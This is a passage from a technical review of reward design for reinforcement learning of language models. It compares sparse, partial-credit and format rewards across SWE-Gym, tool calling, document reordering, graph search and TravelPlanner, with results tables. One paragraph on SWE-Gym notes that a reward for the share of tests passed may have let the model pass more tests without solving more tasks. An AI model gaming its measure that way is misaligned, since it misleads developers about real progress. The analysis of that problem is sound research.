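In other TextWorld runs in the same paper, results depended heavily on the algorithm. On a harder game that needed eight correct steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started with a success rate of 1%. PPO raised it to 59%, apparently with a reward only at the end of the game, whereas GRPO reached 2% and RLOO fell to 0%. A 1% success rate still gives about 50 wins in 5,000 games. PPO compares each game with its value network's estimate, so it can learn from a win even if every other attempt at that game fails. GRPO and RLOO can learn only when attempts at the same game include both successes and failures. That can't fully explain the gap, because GRPO also reached only 79%, compared with PPO's 98%, on an easier game that the 7-billion-parameter model already won 65% of the time before training.

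The larger effect came from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks such as fixing bugs in real software projects. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained Qwen3-8B on 90 tasks with GRPO, using groups of four attempts per task, and tested it on 25 others. They compared a reward of one point for passing the full test suite with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. They also tried rewards based on tests written by other models.

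| Reward | Reported success |
|---|---|
| No training | 4.0% |
| Full test suite passed or not | 4.2% |
| Share of tests passed | 22% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

This is what we would expect if the problem was missing signal, since at a 4% success rate all four rollouts in a group fail about 85% of the time. The reward that worked was still given only once, at the end of each attempt, so the benefit came from grading the result more finely, not from assigning credit to individual turns.

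The gap is hard to interpret because it's unclear what the scores measure. The results table lists success rates, but according to the description of the experiments, SWE-Gym scores are test suite passing ratios. With 25 tasks and one attempt at each, a success rate would have to be a multiple of 4%, and 22% isn't. If the score is the average share of tests passed, the dense reward directly rewarded what the evaluation measured, and the model may have learned to pass more tests without completing many more tasks. The comparison with model-written tests has the same problem, though it does suggest that the tests' quality matters as well as their number.

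Partial credit also wasn't sufficient by itself. In a related SWE-Gym comparison, the score reached the same 22% when the agent could make 40 tool calls per task, but training left it at 3% when the limit was ten.

### Partial credit for tool calls

A tool call has several parts that a program can check separately, which makes it a natural candidate for partial credit. The model must choose a tool, name its parameters and fill in their values. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, designed a reward around these parts. It gives one point for the correct format and a correctness score between −3 and 3:

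correctness = 6 × (points earned / points available) − 3

The points cover the overlap in tool names, the overlap in parameter names, and each correct value. Suppose the reference call uses a weather tool to get the forecast for Paris on Friday. A call can get one point for the tool name, one for the parameter names "city" and "date", and one for each of the two values, for a total of four. A call with the right city but the wrong date gets three points and scores 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5. An exact-match reward would give it the same score as a call that got everything wrong.

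Training with this reward and GRPO improved results by 17% over the untrained models and by 15% over models trained with SFT. These comparisons show that the complete method works, but not how much the partial credit contributed, because neither baseline used reinforcement learning with a coarser reward. Qian and colleagues also varied the reward. They concluded that splitting it into finer parts made learning more stable and effective, and that changing the relative size of the terms during training helped models move from simple to complex behavior. They also found that rewarding longer reasoning could make performance worse, so adding terms to the reward doesn't always help.

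The formula can also give partial credit to a useless call. Suppose the model sends "Paris" and "Friday" to a traffic tool that happens to use the same parameter names. Taken literally, the published formula gives no point for the tool but three for the parameters, so the score is again 1.5, the same as for a call with a single wrong value. *MATCH* (2026) calls this problem credit leakage and proposes a gate that checks the arguments only if the tool name is correct. Its reward still gives partial credit for the right tool with some wrong arguments, because a purely binary reward would be sparse. It also keeps the weight on format small, so that correct tool calls remain the main source of reward.

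### Reordering a document

In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared partial credit with exact matching on two models. They removed two to eight paragraphs from a long document, shuffled them, and trained a model to put them back in the right places. The dense reward was the share of paragraphs in the correct position, provided the answer used every option exactly once. The sparse reward was 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise.

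The difference between these rewards grows quickly with the number of missing paragraphs. With two, the order is either right or wrong, so the rewards are identical. With eight, there are 40,320 possible orders, so a model that guessed at random would almost never earn the sparse reward. But it would place one paragraph correctly on average, and so earn an average of 0.125 from the dense reward.

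Xiao and colleagues tested the trained models on RULER, a benchmark of finding and combining information in long texts. Training with the dense reward raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 58.76 to 67.12 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M's from 68.86 to 72.20. With the sparse reward, the Llama model did about as well, but the Qwen model did much worse. Xiao and colleagues suspect that successes were too rare to keep training stable.

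That explanation leaves open why the sparse reward hurt only one model. The Qwen model had the higher RULER score before training, so the result can't be explained simply by weaker models needing denser rewards. The Qwen model was also sensitive to the choice of training data. When Xiao and colleagues trained on 5,000 documents that all had the same number of missing paragraphs, it scored between 64.69 and 65.83, below its untrained score, while the Llama model still improved. The Qwen model's trouble with the sparse reward may therefore reflect a more general fragility under this training.

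The order of the problems may also have helped training with the sparse reward. Training began with two missing paragraphs, where a random guess is right half the time, and gradually moved to eight. With the dense reward, this order beat a random one by about two points on both models. It would plausibly matter more with the sparse reward, since it gives the model a chance to succeed before it reaches the hardest problems.

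### When the model never succeeds

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested methods for sparse rewards in the extreme case where the model earns none. The prompt lists the links in a star-shaped graph and names its center and the end of one arm, and the model must write out the path between them. On graphs with ten arms of length ten, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct path, so ordinary training with Dr. GRPO had nothing to reinforce.

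They tried three alternatives:

- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by sampling several continuations from just before and just after it, and comparing how often they succeed.
- Progress Rewards does the same with continuations from a different policy, called a prover, and adds the result to the outcome reward.
- Best-of-N fine-tuning trains the model to produce at least one correct answer among several attempts, which should encourage variety.

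All three stayed at zero. VinePPO scores each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer, as estimated from continuations. When no continuation reaches the right answer, that estimate is zero before and after every step, so every step scores zero. These dense rewards then contain no more information than the final answer check. Progress Rewards failed for the same reason with its standard prover.

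Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Progress Rewards provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Roughly half of the steps or more now received nonzero scores, yet the model still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh think the provers behaved too differently from the model in training, so steps that helped a prover were of little use to the model. This result is more troubling for dense rewards than VinePPO's failure, because here the model did receive nonzero step scores. Best-of-N fine-tuning became unstable because very low success rates gave its negative updates too much weight.

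The methods did work on graphs with three arms of length three, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. VinePPO needed fewer training iterations than Dr. GRPO, although each iteration took more computation. Better credit assignment thus sped up learning when the model already had some successes.

Prakash and Buvanesh didn't test partial credit computed by a rule, such as a score for each correct link in the path. Unlike VinePPO's scores, this would give a signal even if no response reached the right answer. The rule would need careful design, because the prompt names both ends of the path and a score for correct nodes would reward the model for copying them. The experiments used a single small model and one artificial task, so they don't show that dense rewards always fail when the model starts with no correct answers.

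Changing the problems did work. Prakash and Buvanesh kept the same outcome reward and Dr. GRPO, but mixed the hard graphs in equal proportion with easier ones that had five arms of length five. The model learned the easier graphs first and then began to solve the hard ones.

Very easy graphs didn't help. With two arms of length five, the model often learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five arms of length two, it learned a simple lookup and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. In both cases its training reward leveled off near 0.5, because it solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. A mixture of all four kinds of graph worked, so the researchers didn't have to know in advance which difficulty would help. They suggest that the intermediate graphs taught the model reusable skills, such as following an arm to its end and then trying another,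 and that these skills made correct paths on the hard graphs likely enough to appear in its samples.

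## The case that the right reward depends on the size and ability of the model

In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments, the outcome reward began to work on hard graphs once the model had changed. This fits a third view of reward design, in which the best reward depends on the model. A weak model needs credit for partial progress because it rarely completes a task, while a strong model succeeds often enough to learn from the final result. For the strong model, extra reward terms may add little or even hinder its learning. If this is right, a reward tuned on a small model could be a poor choice for a large one.

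### Why a reward can suit one model and not another

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out part of the mechanism. They studied learned reward models of the kind that developers train on human preferences. Developers usually judge such a model by its accuracy, which is the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues showed that the speed of training also depends on reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, this is

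Var(r) = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where E is the average over pairs of responses y and y′ that π produces independently. The variance is high if the reward gives clearly different scores to the responses that this policy is likely to write. A reward model can rank every possible response correctly and still have a variance close to zero, because it may give nearly the same score to all the likely ones.

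In their main theorem, Razin and colleagues proved that a policy's expected reward takes time at least proportional to V^(−1/3) to rise by a fixed amount, where V is the variance of the starting policy's reward, averaged over the training prompts. Language models use the softmax function to turn internal scores into probabilities, which makes the gradient shrink as the variance does. A small gradient could in principle grow quickly once training began, so Razin and colleagues also proved that low variance prevents this. The minimum time doubles only when the variance falls eightfold, but real training can take much longer than the minimum.

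Suppose a task has ten requirements. A weak policy meets either two or six of them, with equal probability, and a strong policy meets either nine or ten. One reward gives 1 for meeting all ten and 0 otherwise, and the other gives partial credit equal to the share of requirements met.

| Policy | Variance of the all-or-nothing reward | Variance of the partial-credit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (2 or 6 of 10) | 0 | 0.04 |
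| Strong (9 or 10 of 10) | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

The weak policy can learn only from partial credit. For the strong policy, the all-or-nothing reward has 100 times the variance, as expected under the third view.

Under GRPO, the strong policy learns equally well from either reward because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The weak policy still gets no signal from the all-or-nothing reward. Low variance is therefore a reason to give weak models partial credit, but not to withhold it from strong ones. The theorem covers plain policy-gradient training without this division, although Razin and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with GRPO.

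They also proved that the best reward model can differ between policies. For example, there may be two excellent responses, A and B, and two reward models, one that gives a high score only to A and one only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B will improve quickly with the reward for A and extremely slowly with the reward for B. For a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A, the reward for B works better. In the proof, all the policies have the same expected true reward, so they are equally able. The theorem therefore implies that a reward has to distinguish between the responses that a particular policy produces, which may differ even between equally able models. It doesn't imply that weak models need denser rewards. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

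Experiments by Razin and colleagues support this. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models, and used a separate high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. After one pass through the data, the gain in the stand-in's score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to one reward model that they had deliberately made accurate but low in variance. In the first few passes, training on an imperfect reward model even raised the stand-in's score faster than training on the stand-in itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models stopped sooner and could reverse.

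Another experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models, with three runs per combination. The reward model that gave the best result depended on the policy. High variance did not guarantee the best result. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest gains in the stand-in's score.

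### Four rewards for planning a trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse and dense rewards across model sizes, which Razin and colleagues didn't do. It uses TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip. A typical request asks for three days in Myrtle Beach, starting from Washington, for at most $1,400. The agent looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions in a local database and then writes an itinerary. Another language model converts the itinerary into structured data, and a program checks it against eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and against the user's hard constraints, such as budget, room type and cuisine.

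For each group, the micro score is the share of checks that the plan passes, and the macro score is 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. A plan counts as a success only if both macro scores are 1. Wu and colleagues built four rewards from these scores:

- SUM adds the two micro scores, the two macro scores and the success score.
- MACRO adds the two macro scores and the success score.
- SUCCESS gives 1 for a full success and 0 for anything else.
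- CURRICULUM uses SUM for the first two passes through the training data, MACRO for the next two and SUCCESS for the last.

Suppose a plan satisfies every hard constraint but breaks one of the eight commonsense rules. SUM gives it 0.875 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2.875 out of 5, MACRO gives 1 out of 3, and SUCCESS gives 0.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned each of three Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 1,198 successful attempts by a much larger DeepSeek model. They then ran GRPO on 1,000 synthetic requests, with eight attempts per request. For each model size, they changed only the reward between runs. The table gives the percentage of successful plans on 1,000 test requests.

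| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| After SFT | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| SFT, then SUM | 33.1 | 47.0 | **62.8** |
| SFT, then MACRO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| SFT, then SUCCESS | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| SFT, then CURRICULUM | **34.9** | **49.9** | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the right reward depends on the model's size. In their account, small models have trouble learning which actions in a long attempt deserve credit, so they benefit from guidance in stages. The 7-billion-parameter model can use detailed feedback directly, and changing the reward partway through slightly restricts it.

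They describe the larger model as favoring "simpler dense rewards", but SUM is simple only in that it stays the same throughout training. It has five terms, more than MACRO or SUCCESS. SUCCESS, which rewards only full success, came second at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. It was behind the best reward by 1.1 points at 1.5 billion, 3.3 at 3 billion and 1.9 at 7 billion. These results don't support the idea that small models need partial credit and large ones can do without it.

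Supervised fine-tuning probably explains why the sparse reward worked so well on the smallest model. At a success rate of 6.9%, all eight attempts in a group would fail about 56% of the time if every request were equally hard. The true share is higher because requests vary in difficulty, but many groups would still have contained a success, whereas almost none would have without fine-tuning.

### How secure the rankings are

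With 1,000 test requests, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of just over 2 points. All the models answered the same requests, which may make the differences somewhat more precise. Even so, several rankings are uncertain. The three best rewards at 1.5 billion parameters are within 1.8 points of one another, all four at 3 billion are within 3.3, and SUM leads SUCCESS by 1.9 at 7 billion.

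The contrast between CURRICULUM and SUM is stronger. CURRICULUM scored 2.9 points higher than SUM at 3 billion parameters and 5.8 points lower at 7 billion. This 8.7-point swing has a standard error of about 3, so the choice of test requests is unlikely to explain it.

Training also introduces chance into the scores, because another run with the same settings would sample different attempts and produce a different model. Wu and colleagues report one score for each combination of size and reward, without error bars, so their results can't show how much scores would vary between runs.

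With the MACRO reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 30.1% with GRPO and 36.9% with DAPO. That gap of 6.8 points was larger than the 4.8 points between the best and worst rewards at that size. Yet DAPO in this experiment discarded groups whose responses all received the same reward and didn't sample replacements, which should do little except change the size of the updates. On the larger models, DAPO scored 2.6 and 4.4 points below GRPO. These results suggest that either the size of the updates matters a great deal or results vary widely between runs.

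The training data made a much larger difference than the reward. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with CURRICULUM, it succeeded on 25.9% of the test after training on hard requests alone and on 49.9% after training on a mix of easy, medium and hard requests. Prakash and Buvanesh also found that including easier problems helped the model more than partial credit did.

### What happened on other tasks

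Wu and colleagues also tested the trained models on seven sets of general-knowledge questions, letting the models search Wikipedia for answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| SFT, then SUM | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| SFT, then MACRO | **25.6** | 34.2 | **42.9** |
| SFT, then SUCCESS | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
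| SFT, then CURRICULUM | 16.9 | **35.0** | 41.1 |

The 7-billion-parameter model produced its best travel plans when trained with the SUM reward, but this training made it worse at answering questions than it had been before reinforcement learning. Its accuracy fell on all seven question sets, and a drop from 53.6% to 37.6% on one of them, Bamboogle, accounts for nearly half of the average decline. Wu and colleagues think that overly dense rewards fit the model too closely to travel planning.

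Density can't be the whole explanation, because SUCCESS, the sparsest reward, also lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average by 3.2 points. At 1.5 billion parameters, CURRICULUM produced the best travel plans but the lowest accuracy on questions. MACRO came first or second on the questions at every size. A developer who cared mainly about general ability could reasonably choose MACRO for all three models, so whether the right reward appears to change with size depends partly on which task the developer measures.

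### Repeated runs on the same benchmark

The idea of moving from dense to sparse rewards on TravelPlanner came from *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). This LinkedIn study trained the newer Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, using GRPO on 180 requests. It describes no supervised fine-tuning before this stage. Its four rewards had the same components as Wu and colleagues' rewards, but a plan scored zero unless it followed a required data structure. A plan that met every requirement received the maximum score under all four.

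They trained each model five times with each reward. The table gives the average percentage of successful plans with a 95% confidence interval.

| Reward | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Dense, as in SUM | 39.9 ± 4.3 | 42.3 ± 8.0 |
| By category, as in MACRO | 13.3 ± 23.2 | 44.1 ± 9.4 |
| Full success only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.3 ± 14.1 |
| Dense to sparse in stages | 27.1 ± 12.6 | 47.0 ± 6.9 |

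The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are much better evidence that some models need partial credit. The dense reward worked, the category-level reward failed in three of five runs, and the success-only reward failed in all five. Zhu and colleagues describe these failures as collapses, but with the success-only reward, the model may never have started to learn. It produced no valid plans in testing either before or after training, as would happen if every attempt earned zero. The dense reward could reinforce even an occasional valid plan that met only some of the requirements.

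The larger model learned from all four rewards, and the differences in results were not statistically significant. It did not need partial credit, but there is no sign that partial credit impaired its learning.

The confidence intervals also show that a single run can be misleading. An interval of ±8.0 from five runs implies that individual runs typically differ from the average by about 6 points. In a longer experiment, one run of the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 44% to 26%, then recovered to 51%. Wu and colleagues started from fine-tuned models, which may vary less. But even with half as much variation, chance could plausibly produce their 5.8-point gap between SUM and CURRICULUM at 7 billion parameters.

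The two studies conflict on whether smaller or larger models benefit more from changing the reward in stages. Wu and colleagues found that CURRICULUM was the best reward for the smaller models and the worst for the largest. Zhu and colleagues' curriculum had the highest average on the larger model but did worse than a constant dense reward on the smaller one, and they concluded that it gave no significant benefit. The conflict may be due to differences in the schedules or the starting models, or to chance.

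Zhu and colleagues then trained both models for longer with the dense reward. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 56.4% and the 32-billion-parameter model at 56.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The smaller model also needed less than a third of the computation to reach 90% of the larger one's peak. It had therefore failed with the sparse reward because it couldn't find successful plans to learn from, not because it lacked the capacity for the task.

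### From 104 billion to a trillion parameters

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about much larger models. The paper applies zero RL to two Ling-2.5 base models. The smaller uses about 7.4 billion of its 104 billion parameters for each token, and the larger uses about 63 billion of its one trillion.

Tang and colleagues write that the smaller model needed a hand-designed reward to learn to organize its reasoning clearly and check its own work. The trillion-parameter model learned to do both without it. They see this as an instance of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation tend to overtake methods that rely on human design.

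The evidence for this claim is thin. The main text gives no formula for the hand-designed reward and doesn't compare results with and without it at either model size, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. For the larger model, Tang and colleagues show selected responses, including one about the volume of liquid in a tank that checks its answer against a known formula. They don't report how often either model checked its work, so the size of the difference between the models is also unknown.

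Throughout training, the trillion-parameter model's reward gave one point for a correct answer and one for the required format, like the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The comparison therefore concerns an additional reward for the style of reasoning, and doesn't show that a very large model can do without a format reward.

Tang and colleagues publish numbers on how size affects learning. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, with identical training settings, the trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the 104-billion-parameter model reached 71.7% after 5,200. The larger model learned more in fewer steps, but these results don't compare different rewards.

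Another result suggests that the smaller model mainly had trouble discovering solutions. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the 104-billion-parameter base model on solutions from the trained first-stage model, it scored 86.2% on the same test. It could learn to solve most of these problems from examples, even though it hadn't learned to by trial and error.

### Separating size from starting ability

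A reward affects a model only through the responses the model samples. The number of parameters therefore matters for the learning signal only to the extent that it changes those responses, and fine-tuning can change them just as much. The three TravelPlanner models for which a success-only reward gives the clearest contrast are an example.

| Model | Fine-tuned for the task first? | Success before RL | Success after RL with a success-only reward |
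|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B (Wu and colleagues) | Yes | 6.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3, 8B (Zhu and colleagues) | No | 0.0% | 0.0% in all five runs |
| Qwen3, 32B (Zhu and colleagues) | No | 0.6% | 44.3% on average |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from the sparse reward, while a model more than five times its size did not. Size alone can't explain this difference, but whether the model had some successes at the start of training does. However, the studies also differed in their training requests, output formats and generation of Qwen model.

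A model's initial success rate doesn't predict how far it will improve. The 32-billion-parameter model started with a lower success rate than the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter one but finished higher. At its initial rate of 0.6%, only about 5% of its groups of eight attempts included a success and gave it any signal. That was apparently enough for the model to start learning, and its greater capacity may then have helped it improve further.

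The pattern is similar in mathematics. JustRL's distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, did well with a binary reward, but DeepSeek's base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, did not improve meaningfully.

A single measure of ability also does not determine which reward is best. In Xiao and colleagues' document-ordering experiments, the model that did badly with the sparse reward had the higher starting score. Kansal and Jha's results are erratic, but they also weaken the idea that guidance matters most for weaker models, since their path reward appeared to help only after fine-tuning had made the model stronger.

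Developers can check part of this before training by counting how often each candidate reward gives different scores within a group. For the fine-tuned models in Wu and colleagues' study, the success-only reward would have given a signal in roughly 44% of groups at 1.5 billion parameters, 65% at 3 billion and 83% at 7 billion, again assuming that all requests were equally hard. This count is more informative than the number of parameters, but it doesn't show whether the signal leads the model towards complete solutions. The count also changes as the model improves, so a reward that is too sparse at first may become adequate later.

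To test whether size itself matters, researchers could fine-tune a small and a large model from the same family until both succeed equally often, and then train each several times with every reward. Neither TravelPlanner study did this, and in both, the larger models also started with higher success rates.

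## When a format reward helps and when it hurts

The rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and for Ring-Zero's trillion-parameter model both included a point for layout. JustRL's reward had no such point, and all three models improved. Studies that compare training with and without a format reward also reach opposite conclusions, partly because format rewards do at least three different jobs:

- **Making the answer readable.** An answer checker often looks in a fixed place, such as a box drawn with a LaTeX command or a pair of tags. If the policy solves the baker problem but writes "so 25 rolls are left" in a plain sentence, the checker may find no answer and give 0.
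- **Making the policy stop.** A base model may answer the baker problem and then carry on with the one about the florist.
- **Keeping the reasoning visible.** An answer check gives 25 the same reward with or without working, so the policy may learn to skip the working.

A more forgiving checker could parse the plain sentence without any format reward. But it wouldn't stop the policy from starting on the florist, and it wouldn't restore missing steps.

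### What a correct answer in the wrong layout earns

Format rules also differ in the reward they give a correct answer that breaks them. The table shows the reward for each kind of response under four rules.

| Response | Equal bonus | Small penalty | Overriding penalty | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right layout | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, wrong layout | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, right layout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
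| Wrong, wrong layout | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

A small penalty for the wrong layout still scores every correct answer above every wrong one. If the bonus for the right layout equals the reward for correctness, as in R1-Zero, a correct answer in the wrong layout ties with a wrong answer in the right layout. A penalty that overrides correctness scores that correct answer below the wrong one. A gate gives no credit for a correct answer unless the layout is also right.

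These scores assume that the checker can find an answer in the wrong layout. If it can't, the correct answer loses the accuracy point as well as the format bonus, so even a modest bonus works much like a gate.

### A penalty that outweighs the answer

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a format penalty that overrides the reward for correctness. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero RL to ten base models from several families, using about 8,000 school and competition problems for each. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On two of the models, they also tried giving −1 to any response that broke a strict format rule, such as a requirement to put the final answer in a LaTeX box.

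With the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training then collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its responses became much shorter. In the main experiments, which used the standard reward, Llama's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% and Qwen's from 40.3% to 55.2%. Zeng and colleagues report the penalty's effect only in training curves, so its size is hard to judge.

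They explain the harm as a loss of exploration. Many base models can't follow the format reliably at first, so the penalty falls on many correct solutions. Suppose that in eight attempts at the baker problem, two reach 25 without boxing it, one boxes 15, and the other five are wrong and unboxed. If the checker can read unboxed answers, the rules give these advantages:

| Attempt | Answer only | Small penalty | Overriding penalty |
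|---|---|---|---|
| 25, unboxed (two attempts) | +1.73 | +1.60 | −0.38 |
| 15, boxed (one attempt) | −0.58 | +0.44 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, unboxed (five attempts) | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.38 |

The overriding penalty gives both correct solutions the same reward as the five failures, so training makes them less likely and the boxed 15 more likely. The policy may learn to box its answers this way, but in the meantime it uses the methods that worked less often, which leaves it with fewer correct solutions to box.

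Another result in *SimpleRL-Zoo* supports this account. When Mistral-7B was trained on hard problems with the answer-only reward, its responses also grew longer without becoming more accurate. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of responses that earned any reward. An overriding penalty can create the same shortage on problems the model can solve.

The account doesn't explain Qwen's later decline. Qwen already followed the format, so the penalty should rarely have affected its advantages. Qwen may have declined because responses cut off at the length limit never reach their boxed answer. They would then earn −1, while a short wrong answer in a box earns 0. The format rule would therefore act as a length penalty, which would fit the shorter responses. Zeng and colleagues don't test this, but JustRL's accuracy also fell when its developers added a penalty for overlong responses.

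Developers could instead teach the layout with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning starts. Zeng and colleagues tried fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short solutions. The fine-tuned model began reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the base model but ended with lower accuracy. Its final accuracy was lower after 500 steps of fine-tuning than after 100. They suggest that examples with longer reasoning might do less damage. They also found that complex prompts often made training unstable for models that were poor at following instructions, so they gave several of the weaker models simpler prompts.

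This is good evidence against making layout matter more than correctness, particularly for a weak base model. It is much weaker evidence about small bonuses, which Zeng and colleagues did not compare with the penalty.

### Getting the model to stop

Tang and colleagues compared two format rules on Ring-Zero's 104-billion-parameter base model and found that the stricter one helped. The looser rule required reasoning inside a pair of tags, with the answer somewhere after it. The stricter rule also required tags around the answer and an end marker immediately after the closing tag.

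Under the looser rule, responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The policy was giving its answer and then adding garbled text without stopping properly. The stricter rule prevented this, and Tang and colleagues used it for all later training.

An answer check can't discourage garbled text that follows a correct answer, because training reinforces that text along with the solution. The loss function in this stage made the problem worse. It added up the updates for all the tokens without dividing by the length of the response, so longer responses had more influence. In a separate comparison, dividing by length kept responses from growing, so a different loss might have limited the runaway text too. But Tang and colleagues wanted the model to develop longer reasoning at this stage.

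It's unclear how severe the stricter rule was. Under Ring-Zero's reward formula, a correct answer that ran on would still earn its accuracy point. But the experiment is described as giving credit only to properly terminated responses, which would make the rule a gate. If so, a gate worked on this model even though a harsher format rule ruined Llama-3.1-8B's training. The 104-billion-parameter model may have ended enough responses properly at the start to learn from them, but Tang and colleagues don't report how many.

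The results appear only as curves, and the stricter rule added the answer tags and the end marker at the same time. The garbled text suggests the end marker mattered more.

Base models commonly keep writing after they have given an answer. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, noticed that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B would write its final answer and then begin a new instruction. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions have usually learned when to stop, so a format reward is less necessary for this purpose.

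### Keeping the reasoning before the answer

The case for rewarding visible reasoning comes partly from training judges, models that read two responses to a request and decide which is better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning written by GPT-4o, then trained it with GRPO. A correct verdict earned 1, and a response in the wrong format lost 0.5. They also repeated the GRPO stage from the same fine-tuned model without the format penalty.

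The first row of the table gives the percentage of the judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after a misleading cue was added. A cue could be a confident tone in the worse response, or a note that 90% of people preferred it. The other rows show how often the judge chose the response known to be better on four general tests.

| Test | Without format term | With format term |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts overturned by cues (lower is better) | 13.6 | **10.8** |
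| RewardBench | 77.9 | **79.7** |
| JudgeBench | 42.9 | **49.7** |
| RMB | **63.4** | 60.7 |
| RM-Bench | **60.9** | 59.3 |

Zhou and colleagues think that without the format term, the judge tended to give a verdict without reasoning first, which made it easier to mislead, but they don't report how much reasoning each judge wrote. The 2.8-point difference in overturned verdicts is too large to be explained by the choice of test items, since each figure covers more than 3,000 verdicts. However, the comparison is between only one training run with the format term and one without it.

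The JudgeBench gain is less secure than its size suggests. Zhou and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the reasoning examples for fine-tuning, while keeping the GRPO stage the same. JudgeBench scores ranged from 40.6 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 49.7 with GPT-4o. A judge fine-tuned to give verdicts without any reasoning scored 45.4, better than two of the three judges that had learned from reasoning examples, so visible reasoning can't be the only thing that affects this score.

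Wu, Wei and colleagues tested a format reward on mathematics in several languages. Their method, polyGRPO, asks a model to solve the same problem by reasoning in different languages, then uses GRPO to compare the attempts. A correct answer earns one point. A second point goes to any response that has a marked reasoning section of at least 100 characters and gives the answer after four hash marks. The minimum length is meant to stop the policy from earning the second point with a single cursory sentence of reasoning.

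In an ablation, Qwen2.5-Instruct models were trained without the reward point for format and tested on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages.

| Model | Languages | Without format reward | With format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | All 11 | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| 3B | English | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| 7B | All 11 | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| 7B | English | 88.4% | 94.0% |

Wu, Wei and colleagues found that without the format reward, the models often skipped steps, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves. This happened mainly in languages with less training data, such as Thai and Swahili, and especially in smaller models. The reward therefore seems to have preserved the reasoning steps and limited irrelevant text.

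The format reward may also have made answers easier to grade. In testing, a rule-based program extracted the final answers, and the prompt asked for the same layout as in training. A model trained to use that layout could score higher simply because the program missed fewer of its correct answers. Reading a sample of the responses marked wrong would show how often the program missed a correct answer.

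The English results are also hard to compare with the untrained model's. The paper gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's English score before training as 81.2% in one table and 89.2% in another. Training without the format reward produced 88.4%, which is a clear improvement over the first figure but a slight decline from the second. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the English gain of 2.4 points amounts to six problems out of 250.

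The choice of layout can also matter, and the better choice can depend on the language. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, Wu, Wei and colleagues also tried a layout modeled on DeepSeek-R1's. With that layout, average accuracy across all languages rose from 74.8% to 76.1%, but English accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.8%.

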